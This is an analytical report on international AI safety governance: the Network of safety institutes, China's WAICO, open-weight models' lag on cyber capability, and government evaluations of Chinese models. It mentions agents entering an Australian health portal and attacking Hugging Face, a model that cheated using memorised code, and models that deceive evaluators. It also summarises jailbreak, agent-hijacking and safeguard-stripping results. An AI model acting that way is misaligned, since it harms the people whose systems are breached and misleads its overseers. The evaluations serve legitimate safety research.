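It is unclear whether Kenya signed. *China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter article by aicentral, names Kenya among the African founders, along with South Africa and Ethiopia. China's Foreign Ministry names only five of the other signatories, and Kenya isn't one of them. KBC, Kenya's national broadcaster, names the same five and doesn't mention Kenya signing, but its report follows the Chinese account so closely that this omission is weak evidence. An official statement supports Ethiopia's signature, but only the newsletter supports Kenya's, so Kenya's should count as unconfirmed.

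If the newsletter is right, Kenya belongs to both groups. The two memberships would be compatible, because the Network doesn't forbid its members to join other bodies and WAICO is open to everyone. Kenya would have access to testing methods through the Network and to training and technology through WAICO. A small state with little leverage over either superpower could reasonably want both.

### A map of fifteen bodies

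Guey and colleagues drafted their comparison of 15 AI arrangements a month before the signing, so they worked from WAICO's proposed design. Besides breadth of membership, they scored how strongly each body's public documents emphasise particular principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety to place each body on a scale of "orientation". A separate score, from 0 to 2, measures how much emphasis each body puts on closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

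| Body | Breadth of membership, 0 to 1 | Orientation | Emphasis on the development gap, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel on AI | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 |
| African Union AI strategy | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 |
| GPAI | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 |
| The Network | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 0 |

None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies in the study gets the top score for development, and most get zero. Only WAICO and an earlier Chinese declaration combine universal membership with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO was designed for a position that no existing organisation occupied. This seems to explain its appeal to developing countries.

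The orientation scale needs more caution. It places safety opposite sovereignty and development, although a government can want all three. A body that emphasised all five principles as strongly as possible would score +1 and appear to lean towards China's side of the map, because three principles count on that side and two on the other. The individual scores are also debatable. The Network gets zero for development, yet it promises in its mission statement to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development". A more generous reader might have given it a 1.

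Guey and colleagues acknowledge that others could score the bodies differently, and they haven't tested whether independent coders would agree. They scored WAICO on its intentions because it had no record to examine. The three lead authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which is a reason to check their scores but not to dismiss them. They have published their data so that others can check the scores.

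They also made three predictions, which the signing gives a first chance to test. They expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies, and the known signatories fit this well. They expected no political condition for membership, and there is no sign of one in the Chinese account of the agreement or the mix of signatories. They expected little overlap with GPAI. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, so the two groups are less separate than the map implies.

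### "Limited influence"

African researchers had been making a related complaint before WAICO existed. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by 25 researchers and practitioners, says that the debate on AI safety has not meaningfully included African perspectives, which leaves Africans with "limited influence" over an agenda that affects them. The paper also criticises African governments. Only 26.8% of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had a dedicated institute.

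Segun and colleagues' examples differ from those that dominate AISI's reports. False audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. AI-generated hate speech did the same during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. In Uganda, the police claimed that facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. Segun and colleagues worry that a narrow focus on technical risks will cause governments to overlook social and economic risks, to which African countries are more exposed.

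The group also complains about language coverage and wants safety tests in more than 25 African languages. The Network's joint safety exercises covered one, Kiswahili, while Yoruba appeared only in the pilot's tests of general ability. The Network's findings support the complaint, since both the safeguards against jailbreaks and the automated judges did badly in Kiswahili. Other languages with little training data may well have the same problems.

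Okolo and Raji trace the lack of influence to a lack of resources. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and companies in rich countries build most of the leading models. Other countries have to use these models even if the models don't suit local needs. Okolo and Raji also object that Western frameworks gain international momentum before most Global Majority countries have had a part in them. The Network's guidance on testing could easily spread this way.

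Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a different objection, that the institutes test the wrong systems. Both work with Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and they found fewer than 20 published independent audits or assessments of deployed AI in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Latin American governments alone are known to have at least 234 algorithms.

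One of their own audits examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk, so that caseworkers would know whom to help first. The designers had it predict entry into a programme that separates children from their families, because this was the measurable outcome it predicted best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the model tended to find children who resembled past cases and to miss those the state had never noticed.

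The model's advertised score for ranking children by risk was 0.94 out of 1. At the threshold that triggered an alert, it flagged only 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. A caseworker who trusted the higher figure could have overlooked more than a quarter of these cases. Eticas delivered its report in 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

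The system caused harm because of an ordinary choice about what to measure. It wasn't a chatbot and nobody needed to trick it, so no test of a frontier model would have found this fault. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the institutions built to govern AI's future "have no tools for AI's present".

That claim is too sweeping. CAISI found serious weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent after its release, and AISI's testing software works on products already in use. Kenya's proposed institute would examine high-risk systems for bias. Eticas also has an interest in the conclusion, since it would benefit if funders required more audits. But the central point still holds, because the Network's published work concerns general-purpose models, and a model that scores children for a ministry usually isn't one.

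The complaints about influence and about subject matter need different remedies. Admitting Brazil and Nigeria to the Network would give them more say, but its members might still focus on the risk of cyberattacks. The present members might make people in poorer countries safer by testing welfare algorithms, though this would not give those people any influence.

### A technical group

The usual reply is that the Network brings together technical bodies that can test models. It isn't meant to represent every state, and it would get little done if every state sent a delegation. The work includes writing the tasks, running the models and finding out why the software failed.

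Such people are scarce. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40%, or at most nine, had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. This evidence is useful because it comes partly from a Chinese institute with no reason to defend the Network's membership. The 26.8% figure from Segun and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

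Scarcity justifies a small group but not this choice of members. Kenya and Australia joined without an institute, and Japan's institute was not planning any research of its own, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests frontier models, belongs to a body outside the Network. Guey and colleagues did not put the Network in their category of organisations that admit members by capability. Testing capacity helps a country take part, but politics must also have influenced who joined.

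In the joint tests, people also had to make choices that weren't purely technical, such as which answers were acceptable and which kinds of harm to include. Members can find speakers of many languages at home, as Canada did for Cantonese, so they could test in Hausa or Amharic without admitting new members. It is harder for them to know which scams are common in Lagos or how a ministry in Bogotá uses its algorithms. Kenya's researchers contributed this kind of knowledge when they wrote tasks about fraud and phishing.

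Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that countries don't have to acquire capacity first, because capacity follows funded demand and people learn to test AI systems once somebody pays for the tests. Kenya's experience supports this argument. The country received a seat in the Network but no known budget, and in July 2026 it still had no institute.

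## Whether a network of allied governments can make AI safer

A group of governments can be useful without being representative. If the Network's members found the faults in every dangerous model and got developers to fix them, people in Brazil and India would be safer too, whether or not their governments belonged to the Network. Supporters of limited membership think a small group can do much of this work. Critics reply that too many dangerous models come from countries outside the Network.

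### The case for a small group

Supporters first point out that the best models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which are all American, so the Network includes the government with the most power over frontier AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on a widely used index of ability, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The US also has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

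That power belongs to the US government, though, and the other members benefit from it only when Washington agrees. In September 2026 it reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models even from Britain. The premise also leaves out Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* points out that nearly all the models that could run agents capable of breaking into computer systems by themselves come from American or Chinese developers.

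Another premise is that governments speak more candidly when they trust each other. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. They compared it with versions of American models that had some safeguards switched off. A developer would probably not hand over such versions if it expected a rival state to see them.

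This is good evidence of trust between two members, but the other eight had no known part in the test. The two institutes also kept the names of the American models confidential, which limited what everyone else could learn. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, could report only that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

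A small group should also agree faster than a large one. The Network's record is mixed, since it took 15 months from its launch to publish eight fairly uncontroversial areas of consensus. By the slower of AISI's two estimates, the length of cyber task that models could complete nearly quadrupled over a period that long. Fifty members might have taken longer. But ten bodies as different as the EU's regulator and Japan's coordinating office lack the main advantage of a small group, which is that its members want roughly the same thing.

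Finally, supporters expect good methods to spread to countries outside the group. Methods certainly spread inside it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers rebuilt a set of hacking tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in Inspect, AISI's free testing software. China shows some signs of similar thinking. Its national safety framework counts models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities among the risks, though Chinese officials could easily have reached that view without the Network's help.

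Chinese companies publish few test results, however. The Indian Express describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the firm could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The review includes many models from before the first institute existed, and companies may have tested privately. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. More worryingly, it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. Free software makes testing cheaper, but it doesn't give companies a reason to publish the results.

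### How far behind the open models are

The first argument against limited membership is that developers outside the group build capable models and give them away. In July 2026, AISI measured how far these models trail the frontier. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which comes from the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

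AISI paired each open model with the older closed model it matched, then counted the months between their release dates. It gave the models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight need someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of February, which is a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

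The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges. A model may also stall because it plans badly over a long task, even if it has the necessary hacking skills.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the cyber range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that AISI doesn't count as part of the cyber frontier. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, and the headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated both open models because it didn't adjust its setup to get the best performance from them.

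Later estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, looks at Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

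In at least one test, an open model did not lag behind the closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security had seven models attack web applications with planted weaknesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses in every run, and no closed model in the test did better. The firm didn't include any of Anthropic's models, so the result is weak evidence about the very best closed systems, but an attacker may not need one of those to break into a web application.

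AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. CAISI's results show that such conclusions could be misleading. It judged GLM-5.2 similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The gap between models varies even more between individual tests. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% on a private programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

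The lag for help with chemical or biological weapons could therefore be much shorter or longer than the lag for cyberattacks, so somebody would have to measure it separately. One possible tool is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

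### What the lag does to a safeguard

Suppose the Network's members persuade all their developers to add a filter against a new kind of cyberattack. The first model capable of the attack goes on sale in January with the filter. An open-weight model with the same ability appears in May if the lag is four months, or in August if it is seven. From then on, the filter stops only people who use the filtered products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that someone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

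The filter is still useful in August because the members' developers have newer models by then, and it covers whatever those models can do that the open ones can't. A safeguard that only members' developers adopt thus covers the latest four to seven months of progress. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in four months and 2.8 in seven. The safeguard would then deny attackers the ability to complete tasks about two to three times as long as an open model can manage.

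This calculation assumes that open models follow the same trend as closed ones. AISI said in July that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. The organisations with access to that model used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The following month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself and had weak safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would like customers to think that open models are dangerous. But they cite CAISI, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

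GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by the private firm Irregular, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was still the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular also asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code. Memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs the firm reviewed, so part of the apparent skill may be memory.

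The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was therefore about four or five months if Anthropic's comparison is right, and somewhat longer by Epoch AI's measure. Defenders can use this time to prepare, but finding a vulnerability helps only once somebody repairs it, so a few months' notice is worth far more to a bank with a large security team than to a small hospital. Open models can also help defenders. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

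### An attack on Korean banks

The case against limited membership also assumes that harm crosses borders, as it did in South Korea. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, says the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks succeeded even though Korea is a founding member of the Network and has its own testing institute.

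It is less clear that a larger Network would have protected them. Chinese membership would have helped only if it had led DeepSeek to train the model differently or keep the weights private. American systems have harmed members too. The United States had belonged to the Network from the start, but that did not stop OpenAI's agent from entering an Australian health portal in June. Cross-border harm is a strong reason to want more control over developers, but a weaker reason to add members to a Network that has no such control.

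### Testing Chinese models without permission

Critics also doubt that excluded governments will accept the group's findings. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a useful case, because the tester and the developer come from rival countries and much of the evidence is public.

CAISI didn't need the developers' consent for most of this work. To test GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't have blocked the test or given CAISI a specially prepared version. Kimi K3 was harder to examine because Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. AISI and CAISI say the model's hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

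The series began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another of Moonshot's models.

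To combine many tests into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model answers correctly depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. It gives each field equal weight so that three mathematics tests don't count for more than one cyber test. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also compares release dates. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight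 months earlier.

| Chinese model | Published | Source | Comparison with American models | A finding in the Chinese model's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | NIST | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CAISI | Behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks for agents | Most capable Chinese model when released |
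| DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | About eight months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | Four months behind on cyber, six overall | No publicly known hijacking attack worked |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 28.5 | Completed the whole range once in ten attempts |

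### Measurement or marketing

American officials present these results in a way that makes it easy to accuse them of serving commercial rivalry. In NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, says that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST puts cost and adoption next to security in its first summary point. CAISI also reported how often people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking and how often the model repeated the Chinese government's talking points. A flaw matters more in a popular model, and customers may want to know about censorship, but a competitor would want the same information.

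American politicians then use the results to argue for industrial policy. The House Homeland Security Committee cites NIST's finding about GLM-5.3, and the first group of recommendations in its report is headed "Build the American Alternative".

Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) translates a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major model release, and allies to act together against the spread of Chinese AI. In a note above the translation, the Chinese editors warn readers that talk of such "security threats" ultimately serves to lobby the American government to suppress China. This is the opinion of one magazine's editors, so it doesn't show how the Chinese government views CAISI's technical work.

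CAISI's best reply is that some of its findings favour the Chinese companies. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. Eight months later it reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro was usually cheaper. If CAISI only wanted to sell American products, it could have left that out. For the V4-Pro test, CAISI also chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

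DeepSeek's own figures are no more neutral than CAISI's. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro performs as well as American models released only two months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. A third government can check V4-Pro's scores on the public benchmarks, but it has to trust CAISI's results on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote.

The comparison of safeguards is more debatable. CAISI tested the American models with the protections that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters Z.ai adds to its service. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results. Its method is right for measuring what someone who downloads the model can do with it, but less fair as a comparison of companies' products.

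The measurements are probably sound, and AISI's figures for cyber tasks, which come from a different government, support the most important of them. Most of the harm comes from how NIST presented the results. If NIST had published them under a neutral headline and without Lutnick's remarks, Chinese editors would have had much less to object to.

The critics' last premise, that exclusion encourages rival bodies, has the least evidence of the four. China proposed WAICO eight months after the Network was launched, but it might well have done so even as a member, since WAICO's appeal lies mainly in training and development. WAICO also isn't known to have published any model tests that contradict the Network's.

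### Four different jobs

A network limited to allied governments needs different kinds of power to measure risk, set standards, warn of danger and restrain developers, and it has more of some kinds than others.

The members are well placed to measure risk. They can test the public version of any model, and some of them get early access to American models. But their knowledge of Chinese models depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing does restrict access, CAISI will have as much trouble testing the best Chinese models as a Chinese institute would have testing Mythos 5.1.

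The members can also write good standards without China, but they will find it harder to get Chinese developers to follow them. The Basel Committee could rely on foreign banks wanting to do business in London and New York. Z.ai can reach American users without opening an office or signing a contract, because they can download its models. The members have some influence over those users. According to the House committee, American companies increasingly build Chinese open-weight models into their products. A government could require businesses in sensitive industries to use only models that have passed certain tests, which would give Z.ai a commercial reason to pass them. Enforcement would be difficult, since the House committee also found that much of this use is hard to track.

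A limited group can warn the whole world about a model it has tested. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself and that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from trying. Security officials in any country could read this as soon as it was published, although members may not want to publish the most sensitive warnings.

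The Network's members are much less likely to hear about accidents inside Chinese companies. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. Colville also describes how Z.ai published a list of the software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said that future findings would appear in state databases. Admitting a Chinese institute to the Network wouldn't by itself oblige China to share what Chinese companies report.

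Restraining developers is the job the Network is least suited to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If that lead matches AISI's cyber figures, a three-month pause would reduce it to between one and four months. A six-month pause would leave American companies at most one month ahead, and could put them as much as two months behind.

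These figures assume that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed during an American pause. If they make progress partly by training on the answers of American models, as the House committee alleges and several companies deny, a pause would slow them too and the American lead would shrink less. Amodei's limit may therefore be too strict.

Governments might refuse to use the lead to slow down even if it were longer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the policies imply that a larger lead is always better. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A government that thinks this way will treat any safety measure that takes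 a month as a loss.

Developers outside the group sometimes restrain themselves. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because it considered the model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, and Anthropic's researchers still found the safeguards weak a month later. But Z.ai waited without any known pressure from the Network, which couldn't have made it wait longer.

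US control over advanced chips is a stronger means of slowing Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed some releases because it can't get enough chips. But a chip shortage only delays a model and doesn't make it safer, and the other members of the Network have no say in how Washington uses this power.

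## Proposals for a wider or more independent process

The Network's other members could change the Network itself, but not how Washington uses its control over chips. Governments and scientists have also proposed or started several processes outside the Network. The table lists whose consent each one needs and whether it would reduce dependence on governments for money and mandates, on developers and Washington for access, or on a narrow group of members.

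| Proposal | Whose consent it needs | Dependence it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Observers or new members in the Network | Probably all ten members | Narrow membership |
| A secretariat with pooled funds | The members' governments and finance ministries | Money, mainly for poorer members |
| A legal right to test models | A legislature; Congress, for unreleased American models | Access |
| A US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Narrow membership, but only for China |
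| Scientific reports with worldwide authorship | The governments that take part | Narrow membership |
| A body for containment standards and incidents | The governments of the main developers | Mandate, and access to incident reports |
| Inspectors modelled on the IAEA | Treaty members, including the US and China | All four |
| Common principles through the G20 | All G20 members | Narrow membership |

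### Changes inside the Network

Admitting more countries would be the easiest change. A new member could take part in everything, while an observer could attend technical meetings and contribute tasks without having a say in the agreed texts. Developers wouldn't need to consent, because the joint tests aren't known to have used unreleased models. An Indian institute could run the Hindi fraud tasks on its own computers if the members sent it the files.

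To widen the process, the members would first need a rule for choosing who takes part. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compares four such rules for the AI summits. The host can invite whom it likes, countries can qualify by fixed criteria, a core group can invite guests, or everyone can come. The paper recommends a core track on governing advanced AI and a wider track on its public benefits. A country could qualify for the core track through its AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its experts, or its existing or planned regulation.

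China meets all of these criteria for the Network's core, while Kenya would qualify only because of its planned regulation. The last criterion is so loose that most governments could claim to meet it. Still, a published rule would let a rejected country see which condition it had failed.

Velasco and colleagues also want the leading AI companies in the core track. That makes sense at a summit, where ministers want promises from them, but less sense in a network of testers, because the companies would help write the tests their own models have to pass.

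New members might leak methods for drawing out dangerous abilities from AI models, though this risk is smaller than it looks because current members aren't known to share such methods across the whole Network. American officials might also speak less freely in front of a Chinese institute. That concern is real, but close allies could still talk separately.

The Basel Committee's history is mildly encouraging. In November 2008, G20 leaders called for wider membership of the financial standard-setters. The committee admitted Brazil, China, India and others in 2009, and still agreed on much stricter capital rules by the end of 2010. But a banking crisis had made agreement urgent, and the US government supported the expansion. In the Network, one reluctant member could probably block a candidate, so India or Brazil is a more realistic first admission than China.

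A secretariat could handle applications, look after shared test materials and make the Network less reliant on whichever member coordinates it. For the summits, Velasco and colleagues suggest a small permanent team plus staff appointed by each host, and a similar arrangement would suit the Network. A common fund could also pay for work that poorer members can't afford. Kenya's researchers could then run the fraud tasks they write instead of handing them to Singapore.

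The members' budgets are unequal. If AISI contributed 5% of its average annual budget, it would pay £3 million, or about $4 million, which is 40% of CAISI's total annual funding. Poorer members might come to depend on Britain. Fixed contributions for several years would help, because a donor couldn't stop paying after an unwelcome result.

Britain can probably afford to start such a fund. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the latest Budget allocated £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, though it doesn't give AISI's share. But pooled money wouldn't protect the institutes' mandates, because each government could still tell its own institute what not to study.

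A legal right to test models would improve access more, but the Network can't create one. National legislatures have to, as the EU has done for models on its own market. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. For access, at least, this order seems wrong, because an effective international agreement needs US cooperation, while Parliament could pass a law on models sold in Britain without any other government's consent.

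Only American law could remove both vetoes over an unreleased American model. Congress could require developers to submit each frontier model to CAISI a fixed time before release, and allow approved allied institutes to test it at the same time. The White House's request in September to withhold models from AISI suggests that the present administration would oppose the idea.

Legally compelling companies to cooperate might also make them less forthcoming with AISI. A company that now volunteers information about its monitoring system could hand over only what the law requires. Lawmakers could limit the damage by guaranteeing a minimum, such as a version of the model without safeguards and two weeks to test it, and leaving the rest to voluntary agreements. At least one developer might not resist very hard. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei included testing, auditing and independent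 evaluators among his principles for AI legislation, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also discussed AI outside the Network. Their officials raised it during trade negotiations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but their officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024.

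Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House on a regular US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, and on a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House's text gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share.

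The White House said the Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no separate session of the Dialogue that month is publicly known, nor is any role for CAISI or a Chinese testing body.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Network's members have exchanged such practices among themselves since 2024. If the new exchange goes ahead, the US government will be discussing the same subject with China, which has no seat in the Network.

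The Shenzhen meeting produced statements of intent. Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

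The incident channel is more relevant to the institutes. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company must notice and tell its government, American officials must decide that the case is serious enough, and someone in Beijing must receive the message and know which hospital to call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold and technical staff, who could work through the existing safety institutions.

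The first condition is partly met, since both governments already require some reporting, but the threshold for an alert is harder to set. Triolo suggests that any agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that enters a health database and damages nothing would meet the threshold Triolo suggests, but probably not the one Chan expects.

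In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

One objection is that neither government will admit to an accident that embarrasses it or reveals what its models can do, especially during a dispute over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Triolo answers that a channel can be useful when relations are tense, if both sides protect the sensitive information in it. A first alert could also leave out most of that information, like the short warnings that the Network's members could send one another.

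The arrangement does not help the other nine members of the Network. If the channel works, China could learn about an accident with an American model before Network members such as Japan do.

### Bodies that read the evidence

Two bodies already have the wide participation that the Network lacks. One produces the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of advanced AI that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Around a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries, including China, India and Brazil, nominated advisers. A second edition followed in February 2026.

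The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Each year, the panel is to summarize the evidence relevant to policy without telling governments what to do.

Neither body tests unreleased models, and changing that would be difficult. The bodies have no access agreements, and their experts mostly have other jobs and come from dozens of countries. The American export controls of June 2026 would have prevented Anthropic from showing Mythos 5 to most of these experts. A developer would also worry about sending a model without safeguards to a group that has no secure laboratory of its own.

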